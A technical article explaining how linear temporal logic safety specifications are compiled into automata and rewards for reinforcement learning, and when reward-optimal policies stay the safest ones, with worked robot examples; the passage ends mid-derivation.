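# Turning temporal-logic safety specifications into rewards, and whether the safe optimal policy survives

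## Safety specifications, rewards and what it means to preserve the safe optimum

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training moves it towards behaviour that collects more reward. Choosing a reward is awkward when the aim is safety, because a rule like "never enter the stairwell" applies to everything the robot does from start to finish, while a reward scores one step at a time.

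The requirement can also be written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things unfold over time. Engineers have long used temporal logic to check programs, and researchers in reinforcement learning now turn its formulas into rewards. Software compiles the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress towards satisfying or violating the formula, and the reward depends on the automaton's state. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives two practical reasons for starting from a formula. People find it more natural to describe the whole behaviour than to assign rewards to individual steps, and a formula allows an independent check of the finished policy. The learner still maximises reward, though, and the policy with the most reward may not be the safe one.

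### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each transition. The agent normally knows which states and actions exist but has to learn the probabilities by acting, in a simulator or in the world.

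A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can choose randomly, and its choices can depend on the whole history so far. A policy that depends only on the current state is called memoryless.

Comparing policies requires reducing an infinite sequence of rewards to one number, commonly the discounted return or the average reward. The discounted return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₖ is the reward on move k and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The average reward is the long-run reward per step, the limit of (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows. In either case, an optimal policy maximises the expected value.

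Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, prefer average reward for jobs that never end, such as keeping a building clean, because discounting leads an agent to sacrifice long-term benefits for short-term gains. But no single event affects the average, which is a serious problem for safety. A robot that receives a large one-off penalty on its first day and then works perfectly has exactly the same average as a robot that was never penalised, unless its reward stays lower forever afterwards.

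### A robot with two routes

In a simple example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A short route takes two moves, but the first carries a 10% chance of a fall, which ends the episode with no reward. A long route takes five moves, all safe.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal | 2 | 5 |
| Probability of a fall | 0.1 | 0 |
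| Worth of the goal on arrival | 0.9 | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 |
| Expected discounted return | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.6561 |

The optimal policy takes the short route and falls one time in ten. More training would not help, since a perfect learner would choose the same route. Under this reward, the only penalty for a fall is missing the goal. When γ³ is below 0.9, or γ is below about 0.965, discounting over three extra moves reduces the return more than a one-in-ten chance of missing the goal does. Switching to average reward makes the problem worse. If the robot restarts as soon as an episode ends, the short route averages 0.9 reward per 1.9 moves, or about 0.47 per move, against 0.2 for the long route.

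### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the formal language that most of this work uses. Its formulas are about labels, not raw states. A designer picks some yes-or-no facts, called atomic propositions, such as "fall" and "goal", and a labelling function marks each state with the facts that are true there. A run of the MDP then yields a trace, the sequence of labels along the way. Formulas combine the propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and with four operators for time:

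- X, "next": *X green* holds if the light is green at the next step.
- U, "until": *closed U clear* holds if the gate stays closed at every step before one at which the track is clear, and such a step does come.
- F, "eventually": *F goal* holds if the robot is at the goal now or at some later step.
- G, "always": *G ¬stairwell* holds if the robot is never in the stairwell.

Two of the four temporal operators, X (next) and U (until), are enough to define the other two. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes X and U as basic and defines F φ (eventually φ) as "true until φ" and G φ (always φ) as ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ is never false.

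Most of the logic's usefulness comes from nesting its operators. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives (FG goal) ∧ (G ¬trap) as a typical requirement, meaning that from some point on the agent stays in the goal region, and that it never touches a trap. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives a more complex example, in which a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. With p for "at the petrol station", the formula is (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p). The car is away from the station until it visits at some step, and from the next step on it is never there again.

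A trace either satisfies a formula or violates it. In a stochastic MDP, a policy therefore has a satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the formula. This differs from a return, as Hahn and colleagues illustrate with two policies. The first is certain to satisfy the formula but makes progress, as recorded by the automaton, only every tenth step. The second has a 0.5 probability of making progress at every step and a 0.5 probability of never making any. The first policy is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 1 rather than 0.5. But a learner that receives a reward of 1 for each step of progress and maximises the average reward would choose the second, which averages 0.5 per step compared with 0.1 for the first.

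### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi (2013) call a finite sequence a bad prefix of a property if no infinite continuation of it satisfies the property. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a bad prefix, so every violation becomes visible after finitely many steps. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, in which a safety requirement is anything whose breach would be harmful. A property with no bad prefixes is a liveness property.

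*G ¬fall* is a safety property because once the robot has fallen, nothing it does later can make "never fall" true. *F goal* is a liveness property because, however long the robot has wandered, a continuation in which it reaches the goal on the next step would still satisfy the formula. The definition of a bad prefix counts all continuations, including those that the environment rules out, so even if the robot is locked in a room and can never reach the goal, its trace so far is not a bad prefix of *F goal*.

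Adding a deadline to an "eventually" requirement turns it into a safety property. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains an agent on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers on a limited supply of oxygen. After picking up a diver, the submarine must return to the surface within 30 steps. If it is still under water when the 30 steps are up, the run so far is a bad prefix. Without the deadline, no finite run would violate the rule, because the submarine could still surface later.

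Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, *(¬fall) U goal*, "reach the goal without falling first", has bad prefixes, which are the finite runs where the robot falls before reaching the goal. But a robot that stands still forever also violates the requirement, and no finite part of its run shows the violation.

According to *Model checking of safety properties*, a verifier checking a general property has to look for a bad cycle, a loop the system can go round forever. For a safety property, it can do a simpler search for a finite bad prefix. Safety properties also help a learner, because a violation happens at a definite moment, when a penalty can be given. "Eventually" requirements have no such moment, so a learner can keep putting off the required event. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that for a plain "always q", a greedy policy, which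 picks the highest-valued action in each state, is optimal. When an "until" is nested inside the "always", a greedy policy can fail by putting off the required event forever, because each step looks as good as the last.

Safety properties can depend on the agent's history as well as its current state, which makes them broader than a common description of the field implies. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) presents safe reinforcement learning as minimising the risk that the agent enters an unsafe state. That description fits the stairwell example but not the submarine, where no single screen of the game is unsafe and safety depends on how long ago the submarine picked up the diver. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that in such cases a memoryless policy may miss the required safety level or earn less reward than it could. They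 use a standard remedy, the product MDP, which runs the environment and the automaton side by side so that each state also records progress towards satisfying or violating the formula.

### Three uses of a formula and three meanings of a preserved optimum

Doing nothing often satisfies a safety formula perfectly; for example, a robot that never leaves its charger will not fall. The formulation must therefore also include the task, and researchers add it in different ways depending on what they want the formula for. They also describe three different guarantees in similar terms, saying that a method "preserves" optimality or the optimal policy.

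When the formula is the whole objective, there is no separate task reward, and the aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. The reward is only a way to make an ordinary learning algorithm do this. Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable procedure that takes the states, actions, labels and formula and returns a new objective, such that every policy optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the formula. Some policies that are optimal for the formula may not be optimal for the new objective, but no other policy may become optimal. This must hold for all transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them when the designer writes the reward.

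For the two-route robot and the formula *G ¬fall*, the satisfaction probabilities are 0.9 on the short route and 1 on the long one, so a reward that preserves the optimum in this sense must make the long route optimal. The formula doesn't account for speed, so a safe detour of fifty moves would be just as good. An optimal policy can still be unsafe. If even the safest policy in an environment falls 70% of the time, that policy is the preserved optimum.

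**The formula as a requirement beside a task reward.** Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, object that a single cost function erases the difference between what a task requires and what is merely desirable. In their example, the task is to send a packet safely between two computers. Under the first policy, a hacker reads the packet and passes it on. Under the second, the hacker steals it with probability p and otherwise never touches it. Only the second policy has any chance of satisfying "always be safe". Now suppose policies are compared by long-run average cost, with a cost of R per step once the packet has arrived and S per step once it is stolen. The first policy costs R and the second costs pS + (1−p)R, so the second is cheaper only if R is greater than S, meaning that delivery costs more than theft. Adding a one-time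 cost when the hacker reads the packet would not help, because a single event does not change a long-run average. The costs would have to depend on a state that records whether the packet has been read.

Their alternative is to choose the lowest-cost policy among those that satisfy the formula with the highest achievable probability. Goodall and Belardinelli instead maximise the discounted return subject to a safety probability of at least 1 − ε. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, also keep the discounted reward separate from the LTL specification, and compute the policy by mixed integer linear programming.

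These formulations can define different policies as the optimum to preserve, as the two-route robot shows. Ranking the aims selects the long route, which collects 0.6561. A threshold with ε = 0.1 allows the short route, which collects 0.81. With ε = 0.05, the best policy chooses each route with probability 1/2, falls in 5% of episodes and collects an average of (0.81 + 0.6561)/2, or about 0.733.

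How the safety limit is enforced can also change which policy is optimal. Goodall and Belardinelli's system replaces any action whose own risk exceeds the allowance for that step. With ε = 0.05, it would always block the first move of the short route, leaving only the long route, with a value of 0.6561. They claim optimality under the step-by-step limits and credit an earlier method, ProbShield, with optimality under the overall limit. When they write that the product MDP "preserves optimality", they mean that memoryless policies on the enlarged state space are enough. This concerns the set of candidate policies and is little help in judging whether the best of them is safe.

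**The formula as advice.** In the third use, the task reward alone defines success, and the formula is a hint that should speed up learning. The guarantee comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) and covers potential-based shaping, which adds a reward built from differences in a number attached to each state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) restates the result as the preservation of the set of optimal policies. This means the sets with and without shaping are equal, whereas translating a whole objective requires only that one set be contained in the other. Both sets consist of exactly the policies that are optimal for the original task reward, regardless of the formula.

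For the two-route robot, this means that shaping derived from *G ¬fall*, however elaborate, leaves the short route optimal. Researchers who study shaping consider this desirable. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) lists keeping the optimal policy unchanged by advice among its aims, and includes experiments with misleading advice. From that point of view, a safety formula that conflicts with the task reward is misleading advice.

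This happens in an experiment by Jiang and colleagues. A simulated cleaning robot earned reward for finding trash, which tended to appear near people, so the researchers gave it the advice *G human_visible*, meaning "always keep the human in sight". In one version, the corridor also needed regular cleaning, and the best policy was to stay there even when the human went into another room, which violated the formula. Over 100 runs, the learner given this advice through reward shaping found that policy, and at first it learned faster than a learner without advice. A learner with a shield, which blocks any action that violates the formula, kept following the human and never found the best policy.

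Jiang and colleagues report this as a success for shaping, and it was for their purpose, because they state that the discouraged actions are only "not recommended", not unsafe. If the human were a toddler whom the robot had to watch, the same learning curves would show that shaping had failed and the shield had succeeded. A violation penalty, which is a negative reward for breaking the formula, has the opposite purpose to shaping. It helps in the two-route robot example only if it changes which route is optimal.

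## Writing the formula and compiling it into an automaton

Suppose a robot must stop within two steps of an alarm. A reward for this rule has to depend on when the alarm rang and whether the robot has stopped since, but the robot's current position may not reveal either. The standard construction tracks both. It starts from a few yes-or-no facts and ends with a larger MDP in which the robot enters a marked state when it breaks the rule.

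### Labels and the formula

Two atomic propositions are enough for this rule: *alarm*, which is true while the bell rings, and *stop*, which is true while the robot stands still. The labelling function gives every state one of four labels: neither, *alarm*, *stop* or both. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, label transitions instead, so a label can also depend on the action. In both cases, a formula can refer to the environment only through labels, as Bacchiani points out in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026). A formula therefore cannot limit the robot's speed unless some proposition depends on that speed.

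The rule becomes

G (alarm → (stop ∨ X stop ∨ XX stop)).

Whenever the bell is ringing, the robot stands still at that step or at one of the next two. A common shorthand for the bracket on the right is F≤2 stop.

Writing the formula settles questions that the English sentence left open. A robot already standing still when the bell rings has complied and may drive off at the next step. If the bell rings continuously, the formula requires the robot to stand still at only one step in every three. A designer who wants the robot to stay still until the bell stops needs to add a clause.

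### The automaton for the alarm rule

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, an initial state, some accepting states and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and label. It accepts a finite sequence of labels if that sequence takes it to an accepting state. For a safety property, the useful automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so reaching an accepting state means that the agent has broken the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli note that such an automaton exists for every safety property that LTL can express.

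One way to build the automaton is progression, which Bacchiani uses. After each label, software rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy, and each distinct remainder becomes a state. The alarm rule has four, where ψ stands for the whole formula:

| State | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Next state if the robot is moving | Next state if it stands still |
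|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | ψ | Two steps left if the bell rings, otherwise idle | Idle |
| Two steps left | ψ, with a stop at one of the next two steps | One step left | Idle |
| One step left | ψ, with a stop at the next step | Violated | Idle |
| Violated | Nothing can satisfy it | Violated | Violated |

A second alarm during the countdown requires no extra state and doesn't extend the countdown. It creates a later deadline, but a stop that meets the first deadline also meets the second. On the labels *neither, alarm, neither, alarm*, with the robot moving throughout, the automaton passes through idle, two steps left and one step left, and ends in violated. It can never leave that state, because every extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix.

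The same pattern works for any deadline. A rule that allows k steps needs one idle state, k countdown states and one violated state, or k + 2 in total. The 30-step deadline in Goodall and Belardinelli's Seaquest experiment therefore needs 32 states, which matches their appendix (their main text has 31). How much game time the formula allows depends on how many frames the software holds each action. Theirs holds each action for four frames, so 30 steps last about 120 frames.

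Combining several rules can require many more states. Two unrelated 30-step rules have 31 unviolated states each, so tracking both takes 31 × 31 + 1 = 962 states, including one for violation.

An episode can end before the countdown does. If the bell rings on the last step while the robot is moving, the automaton finishes in "two steps left", so the run contains no bad prefix. Bacchiani uses a version of LTL for finite traces in which "next" is false at the last step, so the same run violates the formula. Designers have to choose between the two readings. Under the first, a robot that can end the episode itself, for instance by reaching its goal, can avoid a violation by doing so during the countdown.

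### The product MDP and the safety probability

Each state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is an environment state and q is an automaton state. An action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the environment's probability P(s′ | s, a), where q′ is the state the automaton moves to from q when it reads the label of s′. The automaton reads the label of the first environment state before the run begins, so an alarm at the start counts.

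Hahn and colleagues (2018) update their automaton with the label of the state the agent is leaving, so it lags one step behind. The lag makes no difference on an infinite run, but if an episode stops at the moment of a violation, a lagging automaton never processes the final label and the learner never receives the penalty. Bacchiani, who works with finite episodes, requires the label of the state just reached.

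For any policy, the probability of satisfying a safety formula is then

1 − (the probability that the product reaches a violated state).

Goodall and Belardinelli adapt the proof from a textbook theorem. Because the automaton is deterministic, each path through the environment corresponds to exactly one path through the product. The environment path breaks the rule if and only if it has a finite bad prefix, which happens if and only if the product path enters a violated state. The automaton adds no randomness, so matching sets of paths have the same probability. The probability that an infinite run breaks the rule is therefore the probability that the product reaches a violated state. Where the transition probabilities are known, standard software can compute this in time polynomial in the size of the product.

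Suppose the robot tries to stop whenever an alarm rings, and each attempt works with probability 0.8. Two failures in a row take it to the violated state, which happens with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so the robot satisfies the rule with probability 0.96 on a run with a single alarm. With n separate alarms, the probability is 0.96ⁿ, which drops below one half at the seventeenth alarm. Because "always" covers the entire run, the probability is 0 if the alarms never stop, and the same would be true for any fixed risk per alarm, however small.

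### Why the policy needs the automaton state

Some policies fail only because they don't take the automaton state as input. For example, suppose a robot must keep delivering parts to two furnaces and never use the same one twice in a row, because each needs time to cool. After each delivery it returns to the same spot between them, where a memoryless policy must choose with the same probabilities every time. If the policy always picks one furnace, the robot breaks the rule on the second delivery, and if it picks at random, the robot eventually repeats a furnace. Every memoryless policy therefore satisfies the rule with probability 0, while a policy that takes the last furnace used as input can alternate and satisfy it with probability 1.

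With the alarm rule, a lack of memory usually hurts performance. Suppose the robot can change speed by only one notch per move, from fast to slow to stopped. After an alarm at full speed, it must brake twice, passing through the state "slow, bell silent". It also passes through that state when speeding up from a standstill. A memoryless policy that always brakes there is safe but never reaches full speed, and one that always accelerates there breaks the rule. On the product MDP, the two situations are different states, so the policy can brake in one and accelerate in the other.

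Tracking the automaton's state alongside the environment's makes the state space larger. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's test environments has 225 grid squares and a rule with a 22-state automaton, which makes 4,950 product states. The learner does not need separate experience of each, because the designer already knows the automaton. After one real move, software can work out what would have happened in every automaton state and update the learner's estimates for all of them. This technique is called counterfactual experience.

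For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli left the automaton state out of the policy's input. They used a recurrent neural network, whose memory summarises past screens, and ran the automaton during training to produce a cost signal. The network has to learn to retain the information the automaton state would have provided, and the product MDP's exact guarantees depend on how well it does this.

### Automata for "infinitely often"

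A finite automaton is enough when every violation has a bad prefix. But suppose the robot must also keep returning to its charger forever, written GF charger. No finite run determines whether it does, so no state of a finite automaton can indicate whether the formula is satisfied or violated. A Büchi automaton reads infinite sequences and accepts a sequence if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. For GF charger, it needs only one state, with an accepting transition for every label that contains *charger*.

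Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. The standard example is FG goal, "from some point on, stay in the goal region". If a deterministic Büchi automaton for it existed, a long enough stretch of goal steps would trigger an accepting transition. One could then append a single step outside the goal, add goal steps until the next accepting transition, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept the resulting sequence, although it leaves the goal infinitely often.

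Nondeterministic Büchi automata, which may offer several next states for the same label, can express all of these formulas. They accept a sequence if at least one series of choices works. In a product MDP, however, the agent has to make the choices as the run unfolds, and Hahn and colleagues point out that choosing well can require knowledge of the future. For example, an automaton might have to guess a coin toss in advance and accept only if the guess is right. It accepts every sequence, since one of the two guesses always works. But an agent would guess correctly only half the time, so the product would give a probability of 0.5 to a requirement that always holds.

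The 2018 paper therefore uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which allow guesses only in a first part that has no accepting transitions, followed by a deterministic second part. For FG goal, the automaton waits in the first part and can jump to the second at any step, guessing that the robot will stay in the goal region from then on. After the jump, each step in the goal region is an accepting transition, but a single step outside it makes acceptance impossible. The jump becomes an extra action for the agent, which can delay it until it reaches a place where it can stay.

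The coin-guessing automaton is also limit-deterministic, so limit-determinism alone does not guarantee that the best policy on the product also maximises the satisfaction probability in the original environment. Hahn and colleagues rely on a particular translation from LTL that does guarantee this. Earlier work used deterministic Rabin automata, which avoid guessing but have a more complicated acceptance condition that makes rewards harder to define.

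### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that emits a reward on each transition. Parac and colleagues illustrate the format with a robot in a grid of offices that must fetch coffee and then go to the office. It starts one square to the right of the coffee machine, steps left to get the coffee, steps back and moves down twice into the office. This earns a reward of 1, but entering the same square without the coffee would have earned nothing. The robot's position therefore determines the reward only in combination with the machine's state. Here the accepting state means success and a separate rejecting state means unrecoverable failure, the reverse of the convention for bad-prefix automata.

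Attaching numbers to the alarm automaton's transitions, for example −1 for entering the violated state, turns it into a reward machine. The format allows any numbers, and plausible ones can make an unsafe policy optimal. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols four corner rooms and receives a reward for each completed round. A dangling electrical wire blocks the way between rooms A and B. The robot can go the long way round and retrace its steps, or try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5. As with the two routes to the goal, the benefit of the shorter path outweighs the risk, so the risky policy has the higher expected discounted reward.

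The 2023 paper's remedy is to mark one of the machine's states as accepting and have the agent first maximise the probability of visiting that state infinitely often, and only then the discounted reward. With this objective, the robot learned to patrol the long way round.

### Errors that no reward can repair

The proof that safety means avoiding the violated state assumes that the labels and the formula are correct. If either is wrong, a learner can find an optimal policy for its reward and still be unsafe.

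Labels can be wrong because real sensors miss events and report false ones. Parac and colleagues call the usual assumption of a perfect labelling function a key limitation. If a microphone misses an alarm, the automaton stays in its idle state and the robot receives no penalty for driving on. If the microphone does not work in the boiler room, a robot that is penalised for late stops has a reason to spend its time there.

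Applying a probability cut-off to uncertain readings does not solve the problem. Suppose the bell rings at one step in a hundred, and the detector responds to 95% of real alarms and to 5% of silent steps. By Bayes' rule, only about 16% of responses come from real alarms (0.0095 out of 0.059). Software that records an alarm only when its probability exceeds one half would therefore never record one.

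*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) compares ways of handling such errors in a small grid where an agent digs for gold. Cut-offs worked when the errors were small everywhere but failed wherever an error crossed the cut-off. A second method kept a running probability that the agent had found gold, but it treated each dig as independent of the last, so agents exploited it by digging in the same square repeatedly. If a faulty model gives an empty square a 10% chance of gold, twenty digs treated as independent raise the estimated chance of success to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A method that accounted for the dependence between readings performed much better.

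Parac and colleagues also maintain probabilities over the machine's states, and they learn the machine from noisy data. Their agents performed about as well as agents with handmade reward machines. This result is encouraging for task performance, but the method requires a good estimate of how often the sensor is wrong, which the reward can't provide. To measure how much a design depends on accurate labels, a designer could copy the set-up of *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which gives agents perfect reward machines and then corrupts the labels at a chosen rate.

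**Vacuous satisfaction.** A robot that never hears an alarm satisfies the alarm rule perfectly. That may be harmless, if the robot avoids alarms by keeping clear of danger, or disastrous, if it does so by unplugging the bell. The formula does not distinguish the two. (Some rewards for progress create the opposite incentive, to set off alarms for the sake of a bonus for clearing them.)

Bacchiani gives an example on FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. An added clause, G (act → F reset), requires a visit to a *reset* square after any visit to an *act* square. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves, and both satisfy the whole formula with probability 1. One visits *act* and then *reset*, while the other avoids *act*. To distinguish them, Bacchiani replaces *reset* with "false", which turns the clause into "never visit *act*". Only the path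 that avoids *act* still satisfies the formula, because it never needed the reset. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that also satisfy the changed formula.

For the alarm rule, the same test replaces *stop* with "false", which leaves G ¬alarm. If every successful run also satisfies this formula, the evaluation contains no evidence that the robot can stop in time. Bacchiani proves that weakening the clause, retraining and comparing the policies can be uninformative, because the original and weakened objectives can share perfect optimal policies. For example, the path that avoids *act* is just as good with the clause as without it.

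**Misstated formulas.** LTL is easy to get wrong. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) describe *Little Tricky Logic* as the first study of how people misunderstand it. They tested how well people translate between formulas and English in both directions, and how well they judge whether particular traces satisfy a formula. They found several misconceptions that have consequences for learners and tool designers.

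Experts also make mistakes. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a rule for a grid of coloured squares that whenever the agent reaches a *B* square, it must stay there for one more step. Their appendix twice prints the formula as (¬B ∧ XB) → XB, which is always true because its left side already includes XB. The formula that matches their description is G ((¬B ∧ XB) → XXB). It needs four automaton states, the number they report, whereas an always-true formula has no bad prefixes and needs only one. Most likely, the paper misprinted the formula and the experiment used the right automaton.

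A third rule in the same appendix is also always true as printed, though this is harder to see. It is meant to require that after reaching *B*, the agent gets to an *M* square and stays there for two steps, all within ten steps. The printed formula is B → F≤10 (M → XM). An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so any step outside *M* satisfies the bracketed part. If the agent is in *M*, it either stays for the next step, which satisfies the bracketed part at once, or leaves, which satisfies it one step later. The reported automaton, with 22 states, therefore cannot have come from the printed formula either. The usual correction is to replace the inner "implies" with "and".

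Either formula, compiled as printed, would produce an automaton that never reaches a violated state. Every policy would then have a safety probability of 1, and a penalty for violations would never apply. Software can catch this before training by checking whether any trace violates the formula. A designer can also test a trace that should fail, such as one where the agent steps onto *B* and immediately off again.

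## Rewards that make the most probably safe policy optimal

When the formula is the whole objective, a reward is faithful if every policy that is optimal for it also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. For a safety formula such as *G ¬fall*, a faithful reward takes one line to write, although discounting can make it unfaithful. For formulas that also require something to happen infinitely often, the first published reward was not faithful, and later fixes depend on facts about the environment that the designer may not know.

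### A cost of 1 for breaking the rule

Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 on the move that takes the product MDP into a violated state, and no penalty on any other move. It can never leave the violated states, so its total penalty for a run is either 0 or 1. Without discounting, a policy's expected total penalty therefore equals its probability of violating the formula. Minimising this penalty maximises the satisfaction probability, whatever the environment's transition probabilities. For the two-route robot with no task reward, the expected penalty is 0.1 on the short route and 0 on the long route.

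The optimal values also give an optimal policy. Let V(s) be the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from product state s, and suppose the agent always picks an action for which the expected value of V at the next state equals V(s). Then the expected value of V after n steps is still V(s₀), its value at the starting state s₀. V is 1 in the violated states and never negative elsewhere, so this expectation is at least the probability that the agent has broken the rule by step n. That probability is therefore at most V(s₀) for every n. The argument doesn't work for "eventually" requirements, because an agent can keep putting them off.

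After the first violation, the agent incurs no further penalty whatever it does, so it has no reason to limit further damage. For example, a robot that has fallen once is not penalized for falling again, because the first fall already makes the formula false. A designer who cares about the number of falls could penalize each one, but the expected penalty would then no longer equal the violation probability.

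In practice, learning without a discount can also leave errors uncorrected. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a cost estimate for each action in each state. After each move, it shifts the estimate towards the immediate cost plus the lowest estimate at the next state. Suppose the robot can wait safely in its dock forever, and all the estimates there start at 0.3. Waiting has no cost and leads back to the dock, so the update leaves the estimate for waiting at 0.3, when it should be 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeated updates would shrink it towards 0. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, say that discounted learning converges because of this shrinking effect, called a contraction. Starting every estimate at 0 avoids the error in the dock, but the general convergence proofs for discounted learning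 still don't apply.

### What discounting does to late violations

Discounting makes learning easier but can change which policy is optimal. For example, a robot has an overheating battery and must follow the rule *G ¬fire*. If it ejects the battery now, a fire starts immediately with probability 0.5, and otherwise no fire ever starts. If it keeps the battery, a fire is certain to start 20 steps later. With discount factor γ, the penalty for a fire k steps from now is γᵏ, so the penalty for keeping the battery is γ²⁰.

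| Discount factor γ | Cost of ejecting the battery | Cost of keeping it | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.122 | Keep |
| 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.442 | Keep |
| 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.544 | Eject |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.818 | Eject |
| 1 (no discount) | 0.5 | 1 | Eject |

Keeping the battery is certain to cause a fire, but at γ = 0.9 its discounted penalty is about a quarter of the penalty for the policy that avoids a fire half the time, so a perfect learner would keep the battery.

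Discounting by 0.9 is equivalent to ending the run with probability 0.1 after every step and counting only the fires that start before it ends. These runs last ten steps on average, so most end before the battery burns. The discounted cost is therefore the probability of a violation within a short random lifetime, rather than over the endless run that "always" refers to.

A higher γ fixes this example but not the general problem. A certain fire is penalized less than an immediate one-in-two risk once its delay reaches 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 steps at γ = 0.999. In any single finite environment, some γ below 1 is high enough. The product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and the expected discounted penalty of each approaches its violation probability as γ approaches 1, so when γ is close enough to 1, no riskier policy has a smaller penalty than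 the safest one. But the γ required depends on the transition probabilities, and no single value works for every environment.

### Discounting events instead of time

Eventual discounting fixes this by applying the discount only at events that matter to the formula. With a bad-prefix automaton, the only such event is the violation itself. The penalty for the fire is therefore not discounted over the steps before it starts, and keeping the battery incurs a penalty of 1. In this simple case, eventual discounting is equivalent to no discounting.

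The technique is more useful for formulas such as *GF charger*, "keep returning to the charger forever". A learner could receive a reward of 1 for each accepting transition of the Büchi automaton, but without a discount every successful run would collect an infinite total, and the learner could not compare policies. Eventual discounting makes the first accepting transition worth 1, the second γ, the third γ² and so on, however long the agent takes between them. A run with N accepting transitions then collects

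(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ),

and a run with infinitely many collects the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). Consider again the policy that is certain to make progress every tenth step and the policy that has a 0.5 probability of making progress at every step and otherwise never makes any. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 10 and the second 5, which matches their satisfaction probabilities of 1 and 0.5.

Some error remains, because a run that makes a few accepting transitions and then fails still earns some reward. The size of the error depends on which automaton the designer chooses. *G ¬fire* also has a Büchi automaton in which every step without a fire is an accepting transition, and with that automaton eventual discounting becomes ordinary discounting. With γ = 0.9, keeping the battery earns 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88% of the maximum, while ejecting it earns 50%. For a pure safety rule, it is better to penalize the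 violation than to reward each safe step.

### Rewards from Rabin automata

The first attempt to design faithful rewards failed. According to Hahn and colleagues, Sadigh and colleagues were the first to derive rewards from general temporal-logic formulas for model-free learners, which learn to act without estimating the transition probabilities. Their 2014 work aimed to find a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 whenever such a policy exists.

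Their method uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts an infinite sequence if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. *FG goal* needs only one pair, in which B contains the steps outside the goal region and G contains the steps inside it.

Each pair's reward function gives −R₋ for a transition in B, +R₊ for a transition in G and 0 otherwise. As Hahn and colleagues report the claim, if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then at least one pair has a reward function whose optimal policies all do too. The claim requires a discount factor close enough to 1 and a large enough ratio R₋/R₊. With discount factors this high, the optimal policies also maximise the average reward, so the two counterexamples in the 2018 paper use averages.

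The first takes place on a grid of four cells. The robot starts in one corner. The other cell in its row has the label g₀, the other cell in its column has the label g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell has the label b. The action *rest* keeps the robot where it is. The action *go* moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula is

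(FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b,

so the robot has to settle in either labelled neighbour of the starting cell and never enter b. This is easy to do with certainty. The robot goes once, which takes it to one of the two good cells, and then rests forever.

The automaton has one pair for settling in g₀ and another for settling in g₁, and a designer who uses the first pair pays the robot only for g₀. If chance takes the robot to g₁ instead, resting there costs R₋ at every step. The optimal response is to leave, although *go* from that cell leads into b with probability p and back to the start only with probability 1 − p. If V is the probability of ending up in g₀ under this policy, then

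V = p + (1 − p)²V, so V = 1/(2 − p).

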